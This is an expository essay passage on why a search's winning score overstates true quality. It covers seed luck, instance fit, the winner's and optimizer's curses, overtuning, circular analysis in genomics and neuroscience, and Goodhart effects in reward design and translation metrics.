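# Using a search score as the final result: circular evaluation, overfitting to the fitness function, and held-out alternatives

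## What a search score is and what a final result should measure

Many methods in machine learning and statistics work by generating options, scoring each one, and keeping the one with the best score. The options may be settings of a learning algorithm, subsets of genes for a diagnostic test, computer programs, prompts for a language model, or reward functions for training a robot. When the search ends, the winner's score is available to report as the final result. Reporting it is circular, because the score was already used to select the winner, and it is usually too high as a result.

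### One round of a reward search

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a paper from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, introduces BIRD, a benchmark that runs published methods for designing reward functions on shared software. One of the paper's figures gives a small and complete example by following a single iteration of Eureka, a method in which a language model writes and revises reward code (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023).

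The task, from the Meta-World suite of simulated robot-arm tasks, is to press a button. A policy is the rule that controls the arm by turning sensor readings into actions. A reward function is a short program that gives the policy a number, the reward, at every time step, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to collect more reward. In the example, the language model writes eight reward functions, all of which pass a check for coding errors. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, then trains one policy with each reward function for a million simulated steps. Reward function A produces the best policy, with 89% success, and H produces the worst, with 0%. Eureka keeps A and gives the language model a record of how A's components (terms for reaching, pressing and centring) changed during training. The language model then writes a revised version of A.

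The 89% is ample grounds for preferring A to H, but much weaker evidence of how good A is. Only one policy was trained under A, from one seed, the number that initializes the random number generator and so determines the policy's initial weights and early trial and error. Another seed would have produced a different policy and very likely a different percentage. The percentage is the share of test episodes in which Meta-World's success flag switches on during at least one of the 500 steps, so an arm that hits the button and then thrashes about counts the same as one that presses it neatly. A's score was also the highest of eight. In the benchmark's main comparison, Eureka also scores each reward function by its policy's best result at up to twenty points during training, so the top score is the maximum of scores that are already maximums.

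A *candidate* is something the search tries, here a reward function. The *search score*, called fitness in the literature on evolutionary methods, is the number used to rank candidates and decide which survive. *Selection* means choosing a candidate by that score. *Assessment* means estimating how good the chosen candidate is from evidence that wasn't used to choose it. The *target* is the quality the evaluator cares about, which the search score may capture only partly. For the button task, the target might be that the arm reliably presses the button, wherever the button is, in a way its designer would accept. The 89% comes from selection, but a final result should come from assessment and measure the target.

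### The reward an agent learns from and the fitness that judges it

The search for a good reward function has a standard mathematical statement. Let $M$ be the environment and $\mathcal{R}$ the set of reward functions under consideration. Write $\mathcal{A}_M(R)$ for the policy that comes out when a learning algorithm trains in $M$ under the reward function $R$, and let $F$ be the fitness function, which assigns a number to any policy. The reward design problem is then to find

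$$R^* \in \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))\right].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for expectation, an average over whatever is random in training and testing. A reader could easily pass over it, yet it makes a real difference here. Ma and colleagues state their objective without it, as maximising $F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))$, whereas *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* writes it in. Read literally, the version without the expectation lets one lucky training run make a reward function look optimal. In the version with it, the 89% is a single draw from a distribution, and the quantity to maximise is that distribution's mean. (Eureka's practice is more careful than its formula: the final reward functions each get five new training runs.)

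The idea behind the formula predates language models that write code. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) distinguished between the reward that an agent learns from and the fitness by which its designer judges it, and showed in simulation that the best reward can differ from the fitness. Their agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each step on which it was not hungry. Drinking earned no fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat.

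The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one gave the agent −0.05 when it was both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, so thirst carried an extra penalty of 0.04 even though the fitness function does not measure it. Every reward function that beat the best one without a thirst term included some such penalty. The size of the penalty mattered, because some reward functions rewarded relief from thirst so strongly that the agent kept its thirst down but did not eat often enough. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) states the general lesson that when an agent is limited in its ability to achieve its goals, the designer can gain by giving it goals that differ from the designer's own.

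The reward an agent collects therefore cannot be used to grade its reward function. Multiplying every reward by ten raises the total tenfold but may not change the agent's behaviour at all. Checking whether a candidate resembles the *reference reward*, the reward function that ships with a benchmark environment and is hidden from the language model, doesn't help much either. In BIRD's experiments, that resemblance had almost no correlation with success at the task. The designer has to train a policy on the candidate and apply $F$ to that policy.

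$F$ and the target can still differ. On Singh and colleagues' grid they are the same by stipulation, because the experimenters defined fitness themselves. In a robotics benchmark, $F$ is a *benchmark score*, computed by a test that somebody programmed in advance as a stand-in for what a designer would want. In 2009, Singh and colleagues defined the optimal reward as the one with the highest expected fitness over a distribution of environments, so a reward function does not qualify by doing well in a single run with one placement of food and water. They therefore averaged fitness over many sampled environments. Their estimates still included a maximum, because they scored each reward function by its best average across a range of learning and exploration rates.

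### Seed luck, instance fit and the instrument gap

The distance between a winner's search score and its target quality has three components, and one line of bookkeeping separates them:

$$\text{search score} - \text{target quality} = \text{seed luck} + \text{instance fit} + \text{instrument gap}.$$

To see where the terms come from, call the winner's search score $s$ and its target quality $q$, both on the same scale. Let $a$ be the average score that the same candidate would get over many new seeds on the same test cases. Let $b$ be its average over many new seeds and many new test cases of the same kind. Then

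$$s - q = (s - a) + (a - b) + (b - q).$$

The $a$'s and $b$'s cancel, so the equation is true whatever the numbers are. The size of each bracket has to be determined empirically for each search.

*Seed luck* is $s - a$, the part of the score that would change if the same candidate were run again on the same cases. *Instance fit* is $a - b$, the part that comes from suiting those particular cases. In the button task, the cases might be fifty fixed button positions, and a reward function could happen to train arms that handle those fifty better than other positions. The *instrument gap* is $b - q$, the difference between what the metric or judge gives on average and what the evaluator cares about. The success flag that accepts a single lucky contact has such a gap.

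Running the old cases with fresh seeds reveals seed luck, and running fresh cases with fresh seeds reveals seed luck and instance fit together. Neither test reveals the instrument gap, because both score results with the same flag. Detecting that gap requires an independent measure, such as human ratings or a physical test.

In an invented example, a search keeps a reward function that scored 90% on fifty button positions. The evaluator trains twenty new policies with it and tests them first on the same fifty positions, then on new ones. Finally, people judge whether the arm pressed the button properly in each attempt.

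| Measurement (invented) | Result | Drop from the line above |
|---|---|---|
| Search score of the winner | 90% | |
| Twenty new seeds, same positions | 81% | 9 points of seed luck |
| Twenty new seeds, new positions | 76% | 5 points of instance fit |
| Human judgement of the attempts on new positions | 64% | 12 points of instrument gap |

The search score overstates the target of 64% by 26 points. Retraining the winner on the old positions gives 81%, which corrects for 9 of those points, but repeating the retraining would not bring the figure any closer to the target.

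The terms can also be negative. If the success flag missed gentle presses and the human judges accepted 90% of the attempts, the instrument gap would be −14, and the search score would match the target exactly because the terms happened to cancel. So agreement between a search score and an outside measure does not show that each term is small.

The averages $a$ and $b$ are estimates and have errors too. If the scores of single retrainings have a standard deviation of 15 points, an average of twenty has a standard error of about 3.4 points, and the difference between two independent averages of twenty has a standard error of nearly 5, which is as large as the instance fit in the table. Testing the same twenty policies on both sets of positions removes much of this noise, since a policy that trained badly will tend to do badly on both.

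What counts as seed luck depends on what the search is supposed to deliver. If the product is a reward function that other people will use to train their own robots, luck in training counts, and the score needs correcting for it. If the product is the trained policy, anyone can copy its weights and keep the lucky result, so only the randomness left in running that fixed policy counts. The same 89% may therefore be fair for the policy but inflated for the reward function, and readers can't tell which applies if a paper doesn't state which product it is evaluating.

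A fall in score on new test cases is evidence of instance fit only to the extent that the new cases are no harder than the old ones. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) makes a similar distinction for image classifiers. It divides a drop in accuracy on new test images into an adaptivity gap, which comes from years of tuning on the old test set and corresponds to instance fit, and a distribution gap, which arises because the new images differ in kind from the old. The paper finds no clear way to separate the two for a single classifier, but by comparing many classifiers it attributes most of the drop to the distribution gap.

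All three terms can be present without a search, because a candidate fixed in advance and tested once is still scored with a seed, a set of test cases and an instrument. For such a candidate, seed luck averages zero, and so does instance fit if the test cases are a random sample that nobody used in developing it. Picking the highest score biases both terms upward, by an amount that depends on the number of candidates and the noise in their scores. The instrument gap exists before any selection, although selection can widen it.

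### Circular analysis in genomics and neuroscience

Biologists faced a severe form of this problem when they began measuring thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, examined claims that two or three genes were enough to classify tumours almost without error. One of their datasets had 62 colon tissue samples with 2,000 genes each, and another had 72 leukaemia samples with 7,129 genes each. The usual check was leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains the classifier on all samples but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for every sample. But researchers had already chosen the genes using all the samples, so each test sample had influenced which genes the classifier used.

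With three genes chosen in this way, the apparent error was 6.5% on the colon data and zero on the leukaemia data. When Ambroise and McLachlan chose the genes again inside each round of cross-validation, using only the training samples, the errors rose to about 15% and about 5%. Splitting the data after choosing the genes did not prevent this problem. One earlier team had split its samples at random into training and test sets 200 times, but all 200 test sets consisted of samples already used to choose the genes.

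In their most telling experiment, they shuffled the labels "tumour" and "normal" among the colon samples, so that the genes could carry no information about the labels, and let the procedure choose genes as before. Over twenty such shuffles, the uncorrected error averaged close to zero with 128 genes and about 10% with only eight. The corrected estimates were between 40% and 45%, about what one would expect from a classifier with nothing to learn, so almost all of the apparent accuracy was instance fit. The size of the bias depends on the data, however. When they deleted six colon samples with doubtful labels, the estimated bias almost vanished. They found this unsurprising, because nearly any choice of genes gives low error once the difficult cases are removed.

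In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009) call it "double dipping" to use one dataset both to select what to analyse and to carry out the analysis. They took brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. Within a region that responds to objects, they used all the scanning runs to pick the voxels (the small cubes that make up a brain scan) that differed between conditions. They split the runs only afterwards, training a classifier on the odd-numbered ones and testing it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the kind of object and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy, and it did equally well on random numbers.

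Selecting voxels without the test runs reduced accuracy on the random numbers to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, but accuracy for the kind of object fell only to about 75%, still significantly above chance. So the circular analysis had produced one false finding and exaggerated a real one, and nothing in its output distinguished the two.

A sound statistical threshold at the selection stage does not prevent this. In a second demonstration, Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responds equally to conditions A and B and not at all to condition D. They located the region with a properly corrected test of A against D, then compared A with B inside it on the same data. The comparison produced false positives in 20 of 100 simulations, although the expected rate was 5%. The selected region was roughly correct, but noise affected which voxels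 at its edge were included, and the selection favoured voxels where the response to A happened to look strong.

Kriegeskorte and colleagues also read all 134 functional brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. Of these, 57 (42%) contained at least one circular analysis, and another 20 gave too little information to tell. They did not conclude that the main claims of the 57 papers were wrong, since the circular analysis might be peripheral or the distortion slight. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* (2019) still lists circular analysis. In its example, researchers find no overall effect on a population of neurons, sort the neurons by baseline activity, and then find that the quiet ones became more active.

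Kriegeskorte and colleagues explain that the same data can be used for selection and for the final statistic if the two would be independent in the absence of any real effect. For example, a researcher who chooses a brain region purely by its anatomy can analyse all the activity recorded there, because the noise in that activity did not influence the choice.

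## Why the best of many noisy scores is too high

A search picks the candidate with the best noisy score, so a candidate with favourable noise is more likely to win. The winning score therefore tends to exceed the winner's true quality, even when the scoring method is accurate on average for each individual candidate. This is called the *winner's curse*, a term from bidding. When several firms estimate the cost of a contract and the lowest bid wins, the winner has probably underestimated its costs.

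### A hundred equal candidates

Let $q_i$ be the true quality of candidate $i$, meaning its average score over endless repetitions of the test, and let $s_i = q_i + \varepsilon_i$ be the score it got in the search. The noise $\varepsilon_i$ averages zero for every candidate. Both numbers come from the same metric, so the instrument gap does not enter. If $w$ is the candidate with the highest score, then

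$$\mathbb{E}[s_w] = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_i s_i\right] \;\ge\; \max_i \mathbb{E}[s_i] = \max_i q_i \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[q_w].$$

The first inequality holds because the highest score is never below the score of the truly best candidate, so its average cannot be lower. The second holds because the winner cannot be better than the best candidate. On average, then, the winning score is at least as high as the quality of the best candidate in the pool, which may not be the one that won. The two are equal only if the best candidate always gets the highest score.

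Suppose a search tries 100 candidates, each with a true success rate of 50%, and the evaluator tests each on 100 episodes. The standard error of each score is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 100} = 0.05$, or 5 percentage points. Any one candidate has only about a 2.8% chance of succeeding in 60 or more episodes, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is $1 - (1 - 0.028)^{100}$, or about 94%.

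The expected best score takes one more step. Each score is roughly normal, so the best one is about 50% plus 5 points times the maximum of $n$ independent standard normal draws. That maximum is below $x$ only if all $n$ draws are, which has probability $\Phi(x)^n$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and averaging over it gives

$$e_n = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, n \, \varphi(x) \, \Phi(x)^{n-1} \, dx,$$

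where $\varphi$ is the normal density. For 100 draws the integral comes to about 2.5, so the expected best score is about 62.5%.

| Candidates, all truly at 50% | $e_n$ | Expected best score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 57.7% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 62.5% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 66.2% |

Inflation grows without limit, but slowly. For any positive $t$, $e^{t e_n}$ is at most the average of $e^{t \max}$, which is at most the sum of the $n$ separate averages, $n e^{t^2/2}$. Taking logarithms and choosing the best $t$ gives $e_n \le \sqrt{2 \ln n}$. This bound is loose (3.03 for 100 candidates), but it correctly reflects how slowly inflation grows, since a tenfold larger search adds only a few points. Even a small search is affected, because the first ten candidates produce more than half of the inflation that a hundred do.

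Readers can't detect the problem from the error bar either. The usual 95% interval around a winning score of 62.5% runs from about 53% to 72% and excludes the true value. In *Inference on Winners*, Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2019) argue more generally that selecting a winner biases conventional estimates and makes conventional confidence intervals unreliable.

### When some candidates really are better

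A search is only useful if the candidates differ, as real ones do. If their true success rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation, $\tau$, of 5 points, and the measurement noise, $\sigma$, is still 5 points, the variances add and the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{25 + 25}$, about 7.1 points. The best of 100 scores is then about $50 + 2.51 \times 7.1$, or 68%.

How good is the candidate that earned it? If true quality and noise are both roughly normal, the expected quality of a candidate with score $s$ is

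$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid s] = \mu + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}\,(s - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ is the average quality of the candidates. This is the *shrinkage* formula: it pulls each score toward the average by a fraction that depends on how much of the variation between scores is real. Here the fraction is one half, so a winner that scores 68% is truly about 59%. The search found a candidate 9 points better than average and then overstated it by another 9. The best candidate in the pool was probably at about 62.5%, and the search may well have missed it.

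The formula does not include the number of candidates. Once $\mu$ and $\tau$ are known, the other candidates' scores add no information about a given candidate's quality, so the same correction applies to the winner as to a candidate picked at random. But estimating $\mu$ and $\tau$ requires the losers' scores. Their average estimates $\mu$, and their variance minus $\sigma^2$ estimates $\tau^2$. If a paper reports only the winning score, readers cannot make the correction.

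### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts call this effect the *optimizer's curse*. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) described a decision maker who picks the option with the highest estimated value and is then disappointed by the result. In their simplest case, three options have the same true value and each estimate has a standard error of 1. The chosen option's estimate then exceeds its true value by 0.85 on average. They proposed the remedy above, a Bayesian adjustment that combines each estimate with a prior expectation.

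Disappointment shrinks as the gaps between the options grow, though more slowly than the 2006 paper claimed. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in that paper's simulation and published new figures.

| Separation between true values, in standard errors | Average disappointment, 2006 | Average disappointment, corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
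| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The old figures appear to be the winning estimate minus the true value of the *best* option, which gives 0.22 and 0.05 for separations of 1 and 2. Disappointment is the winning estimate minus the true value of the option *chosen*. When the search sometimes picks the wrong candidate, the first calculation gives a smaller number because it leaves out part of the loss.

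According to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, taking the option that looks best is sensible, but its apparent value is too high. The post uses a decision tree in which the decision maker first lands in one of many situations and then picks the better-looking of two options. Averaging the estimated values of the chosen options over all situations overstates the value of the whole tree.

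The same inflation occurs on benchmarks with many tasks when a method picks the best candidate for each task. Suppose a method picks the best of eight equally good candidates on each of twenty tasks, with the same 5-point noise and a true success rate of 50% throughout. Each task's winning score is inflated by about 7 points on average, and so is the average over tasks. Averaging reduces the scatter but not the inflation. The method would report about 57% with a standard error of only 0.7 points, which does not account for the 7-point inflation.

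### What makes the inflation larger or smaller

Combining the two formulas splits the winner's lead over the average candidate into a real part and a lucky one:

$$\text{real gain} = e_n \frac{\tau^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}}, \qquad \text{inflation} = e_n \frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}}.$$

A wider true spread raises the winner's true score and reduces how much its measured score overstates it. With $\tau$ at 10 points instead of 5, the winner of the 100-candidate search has a true score of about 72%, and its measured score is too high by fewer than 6 points. *Valuing Winners* (2026) found a matching pattern among estimators. The winner's uncorrected score does best when true differences are large, while cross-fitting, which selects on one part of the data and estimates on another, does best when the candidates are similar.

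Less noise also raises the winner's true success rate and reduces the inflation. Testing each candidate on 400 episodes halves $\sigma$ to 2.5 points. With $\tau$ back at 5, the winner's true success rate rises from 59% to about 61%, and the inflation drops from 9 points to 3. This requires four times as many episodes, but the evaluator could keep the total at 10,000 by testing 25 candidates instead of 100. The winner's expected true success rate is then a little under 59%, practically the same as with 100 candidates tested on 100 episodes each, but the inflation is only about 2 points. A search that uses all its episodes to try more candidates can therefore produce a much higher score without finding a better candidate.

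The extra tests have to repeat every random step, including training. In Section 1's example, policies trained with the same reward function differ by 15 points from seed to seed. Testing one policy on 100 episodes gives a total noise of about 15.8 points, and increasing that to 10,000 episodes only reduces the noise to about 15. Training five policies and testing each on 100 episodes reduces it to about 7.

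Candidates often share part of their noise. If the button positions in a test are easy, every score rises and the ranking stays the same. Suppose the noise in any two scores has correlation $\rho$. The shared part averages zero and does not affect which candidate wins, so only the remainder, with standard deviation $\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}$, inflates the winning score. A correlation of 0.75 reduces the 12.5 points in the first example to about 6. A thousand near-copies of one program behave like far fewer independent candidates. But near-copies are also similar in true quality, which narrows $\tau$, so the ranking depends more on noise and picking the winner gains less.

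The true $n$ can be larger than the number of candidates a paper reports. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, point out that researchers who apply machine learning commonly try different ways of preparing their data, such as filling in missing values, often without realising that this is also a search. They then fail to report it or correct for it. If researchers informally try ten ways of preparing the data with each of ten settings, but report only the settings, they have searched over 100 candidates. If those candidates were equally good and their noise independent, the inflation would be 12.5 points, not the 7.7 that a reader would calculate from the paper.

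### A searched winner against a baseline run once

Inflated scores are most misleading in comparisons. If the evaluator runs a baseline once, and the baseline's true score is 50% like that of the hundred candidates, its expected score is 50% while the winner's is 62.5%. The search then appears to have gained 12.5 points. The baseline has less than a 1% chance of beating the winner, because all 101 scores have the same distribution and each is equally likely to be the highest. A fair comparison tests both again on fresh seeds and cases, or at least gives the baseline as many attempts as the search had.

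A flawed evaluation may favour some methods more than others, even when every method gets the same treatment. Cawley and Talbot's *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010) compared three closely related classifiers on thirteen datasets, most of them with 100 different splits into training and test data. Tuning every classifier afresh on every split left the three nearly level, with average ranks of 1.92, 2.00 and 2.08. A popular shortcut was to tune on only the first five splits and use the median settings for the rest. Applying this shortcut to just one classifier, kernel ridge regression, improved its average rank to 1.23, against 2.38 for each of the others, a lead that was statistically significant but entirely spurious.

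The shortcut was no fairer when Cawley and Talbot applied it to all three. On the heart-disease data, it lowered the apparent error of kernel ridge regression by about 1 percentage point and that of a Gaussian process classifier by about 0.3. It most favoured tuning procedures with noisy scores, which a careful comparison ought to penalise. Reusing test data explained only part of this advantage, which persisted on artificial data with no overlap because the median of five settings is steadier than the single setting a user would get from tuning once.

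### When more searching makes the winner worse

In the examples so far, a longer search inflates the reported score but never lowers the winner's expected quality. With equally noisy scores and independent normal candidates, the real gain and the inflation both rise with $n$, though the gain stays at zero if the candidates are all equal. Cawley and Talbot showed that tuning can also make the selected model worse. They called this over-fitting in model selection, where the selection score keeps improving after true performance has started to decline.

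They demonstrated it on an artificial classification problem whose true error they could calculate. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 examples and, on each, used a numerical optimiser to adjust a classifier's *hyperparameters*, the settings that training does not determine. The optimiser minimised the error in four-fold cross-validation, which holds out each quarter of the data in turn. The average cross-validation error fell at every step, but the average true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose slowly, as the optimiser began to fit the hyperparameters to chance features of the 64 examples.

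The thirteen real datasets showed a similar result. The simpler form of the classifier had a single scale setting for all input features, while the flexible form had a separate scale for each. The flexible form includes the simpler one as a special case, so with perfect tuning it could never do worse. Yet the simpler form had significantly lower test error on most of the datasets. On the heart-disease data, with 170 training examples and 13 features, the flexible form had the better selection score (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better) but a test error of 22.8% against 16.7%. The flexible form was clearly better on only one dataset, of image segments, which had 1,300 training examples. So tuning more settings is not harmful in itself, but it requires enough data to keep settings from scoring well by chance.

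Cawley and Talbot concluded that low variance is at least as important as lack of bias in a score used for selection. A score that is 10 points too high for every candidate still ranks them correctly, while one that is right on average but erratic will often put the wrong candidate first. The 10-point error does matter when assessing how good the chosen candidate is, which is one reason a good selection score may be a poor final result.

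### Overtuning: definition and frequency

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, turned this idea into a quantity that one can measure in any tuning run. At each point $t$ of the search, the *incumbent* $\lambda_t^*$ is the setting with the lowest validation error so far. Every new incumbent therefore looks at least as good as the last, though its true error may be higher. Overtuning is the true error of the current incumbent minus the lowest true error of any incumbent up to that point:

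$$\text{ot}_t = \text{test}(\lambda_t^*) - \min_{t' \le t} \text{test}(\lambda_{t'}^*).$$

Dividing by the largest true improvement that any incumbent had made over the first setting gives *relative overtuning*. A value of 0 means that the search lost nothing, 0.1 that it threw away a tenth of its best improvement, and anything above 1 that it finished with a setting worse than the one it started from. An invented run shows the calculation:

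| Incumbent | Validation error | True error |
|---|---|---|
| First setting tried | 20% | 22% |
| Second | 18% | 19% |
| Third | 17% | 20% |
| Last | 16% | 21% |

Overtuning is $21 - 19 = 2$ points, and relative overtuning is $2 / (22 - 19)$, or 0.67. The last incumbent's validation error is also 5 points below its true error. Schneider and colleagues call this gap, which the winner's curse produces, meta-overfitting. Overtuning requires such a gap, but the gap can also occur without it. If the true errors had been 25%, 23%, 22% and 21%, the final gap would still have been 5 points, but every step of the search would have lowered the true error.

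To measure how often overtuning happens, the researchers re-analysed seven published collections of tuning runs that recorded both validation and test performance. The collections cover many learning algorithms, datasets and performance metrics. All the runs in this part of the analysis used random search or picked settings from a fixed grid in random order. About 60% of the runs had no overtuning, and 70% had relative overtuning below 0.1. In about 10%, it exceeded 1, meaning the search ended with a setting worse than the default or the first one tried.

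These percentages leave out the 38.5% of runs in which no incumbent improved test performance by at least 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The exclusion is reasonable, because dividing by such tiny improvements would give meaningless ratios, but it means the 10% is a share of only the runs in which some incumbent did improve by that much. A winner's curse also makes the measure exaggerate overtuning slightly, because it compares the final setting with the lowest of several *estimated* test errors, and the lowest estimate tends to be too low.

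Overtuning varied widely between collections. FCNet had almost none, while in two others over half the runs had some and more than 15% had the severe kind. To find out what drives overtuning, Schneider and colleagues analysed 14,400 random searches of 500 settings each, on ten classification problems with 500, 1,000 or 5,000 examples. Overtuning was more likely with flexible learning algorithms. The odds of any overtuning were about five times as high for CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, as for a regularised linear model. Having 5,000 examples instead of 500 roughly halved the odds, and replacing a single validation split with five repetitions of five-fold cross-validation cut them by nearly 40%. Longer searches raised the odds, but the effect levelled off after about three-quarters of the 500 settings. The analysis was exploratory and left out interactions between these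 factors, so the directions of the effects are more reliable than the exact ratios.

### Picking a winner and adapting to the score

Random search draws its candidates without using their scores, so the scores affect only the choice of the final winner. Other optimisers use earlier scores to choose what to try next. Bayesian optimisation, for example, fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick promising settings. If some region of settings scored well by chance, the optimiser will try more candidates there. The calculation with $e_n$ assumes that noise doesn't affect which candidates are tried, so it doesn't account for this second source of inflation.

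Schneider and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Schröder, Baratchi and van Rijn that compared random search with Bayesian optimisation on 64 datasets. It separated *selection-based* overfitting, which comes from picking the final winner, from *adaptive* overfitting, which comes from the optimiser adjusting to the validation score. Larger validation sets reduced selection-based overfitting, but adaptive overfitting could persist, and it grew with the number of settings tried. An earlier study of 17 datasets had found no significant link between the length of the search and the size of the overfitting gap.

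A larger gap does not make the adaptive optimiser the worse choice. In the same experiment, Bayesian optimisation had more inflated scores but also slightly better results on the outer test data. Similarly, in Schneider and colleagues' own data, two Bayesian optimisers were slightly more likely than random search to overtune at all, but lost about a quarter less when they did. For a single validation split scored by ROC AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks cases, changing the split during the search widened the gap between validation and test performance but led to settings that performed better on new data. Someone who compared search methods by how far their scores fall on retesting would have rejected the better method in the first and last of these comparisons.

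### Re-testing evolved code pipelines

*Feedback Over Form* (McAndrews, 2026) compares pipelines' scores during an evolutionary search with the winners' scores on retesting. The pipelines are built from small language models. In each one, a model writes Python code, the computer runs it against tests, and the same model or another tries to repair what failed. The search chose the models, their prompts, the number of repair rounds and the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. It kept a population of 20 pipelines and scored each once per generation on 25 problems from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems. McAndrews then ran the winners five times on all 164.

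The paper's headline figure is a 5 to 7% drop from single-run scores to five-run averages, which is 3 to 5 percentage points of the benchmark's total. The best evolved pipeline solved 106 problems in a single run and 98.2 on average. McAndrews reads the drop as evidence that an evolutionary search will select lucky pipelines over good ones. That danger is real, but the drop doesn't isolate it, because a lone model that no search had selected fell by a similar percentage, from 82 problems to 76.6. Noise alone should put an unselected run below its average as often as above it, yet all four configurations in the comparison scored above their averages in the single run.

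Comparing the scores that guided the search is more direct and shows a much larger gap. The winners of the two searches with random sampling scored 88% and 84% (22 and 21 of their 25 problems) before a small complexity penalty, but averaged 57% and 60% on the full benchmark. Based on the variation between full runs, luck in sampling has a standard deviation of about 5 points on 25 problems, so the best of 20 equal pipelines would gain around 10 points from it. Most of the remaining difference probably comes from easy sets of problems and from taking the best result over several generations.

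The ranking also changed. The pipeline with the lower of those two winning search scores averaged 98.2 problems, while the other averaged 93.8. This is weak evidence that the order reversed, because the difference of 4.4 problems is little more than one standard deviation between runs and the two searches scored their pipelines on different problems. It does show that a search score from 25 problems was not enough to determine which pipeline was better.

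McAndrews recommends averaging three to five runs per pipeline during the search, or setting the temperature to zero to remove the randomness. The winner of one search that had used zero temperature solved 18 of 25 problems (72%) during the search but averaged 55% on the full benchmark, where the models ran at the temperatures the search had chosen instead of at zero. Setting the temperature to zero removes sampling luck from the search score, but the score still depends on which 25 problems were used.

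## When selection pulls a metric away from the quality it measures

Selection usually widens the gap between a metric and the quality it measures, and retesting the winner with the same metric doesn't remove that gap. A candidate can score high because it is good or because the metric overrates it, so a search that keeps the highest scores keeps both kinds.

In an invented example, a metric scores translations from 0 to 100. Across a translation system's ordinary output, true quality averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10 points. The metric's error averages zero, has a standard deviation of 7.5 points and is unrelated to quality. Unlike the noise in Section 2, this error belongs to the translation, so scoring the same translation again gives the same error. The scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{10^2 + 7.5^2} = 12.5$ points and a correlation of 0.8 with quality. If quality and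 error are both normally distributed, selecting by score has these effects:

| Translations | Average score | Average true quality | Average overrating | Correlation of score with quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50.0 | 50.0 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Top 10% by score | 71.9 | 64.0 | 7.9 | 0.48 |
| Top 1% by score | 83.3 | 71.3 | 12.0 | 0.38 |

The metric is the same in every row. In the top 1%, the scores have a standard deviation of only 3.9 points, while true quality still varies by 6.5 points. The score is therefore a poor guide to which of these translations is best, although it was a good guide in the full pool.

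As with the many-task benchmarks in Section 2, a larger test set does not reduce the bias from selection. If the system keeps the highest-scoring of 100 translations for each sentence, its average score is about 11 points too high, no matter how many sentences the test contains.

### Regression to the mean and unfamiliar outputs

The example shows plain regression to the mean. The shrinkage formula from Section 2 still applies, with the metric's error in place of the noise, and it shows that 64% of a translation's lead in score is real. Selection is worthwhile, since the top 1% are 21 points better than average, but their scores are 33 points above average.

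In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They point out that if a metric's errors are normal and independent of quality, expected quality rises with the score, so harder selection doesn't make the chosen output worse on average.

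Selection can make a metric badly misleading when it reaches outputs unlike those the metric was checked on. Gao and colleagues give the example of a model trained to predict which answers people prefer. If longer answers were always better in its training data, the model may keep scoring answers higher as they get longer. A search for the highest scores will then pick very long answers, beyond the point where length helps. They call this extremal Goodhart. The metric's errors here grow in the direction of the search instead of scattering randomly around the true value.

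The two effects look different on a plot of quality against the metric. Under regression to the mean alone, quality keeps rising, but more slowly than the score. If quality falls while the score rises, the search has probably reached unfamiliar outputs.

A published correlation between a metric and human ratings describes the outputs in the validation set and may not hold for the outputs a search will find. Even the ranking of metrics can depend on that set. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) examined how WMT, the annual machine translation conference, compares metrics with human ratings. It found that the standard procedure favours metrics sensitive to adequacy (whether a translation keeps the meaning) over those sensitive to fluency, partly because of which translation systems are in the comparison data.

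### Choosing a translation by its metric score

Machine translation has the best evidence on this problem, because it has many automatic metrics and researchers pay professional translators to check them. The older metrics, BLEU and chrF, count the words or characters that a translation shares with a human reference. Newer ones, such as BLEURT and COMET, are neural networks trained on human ratings.

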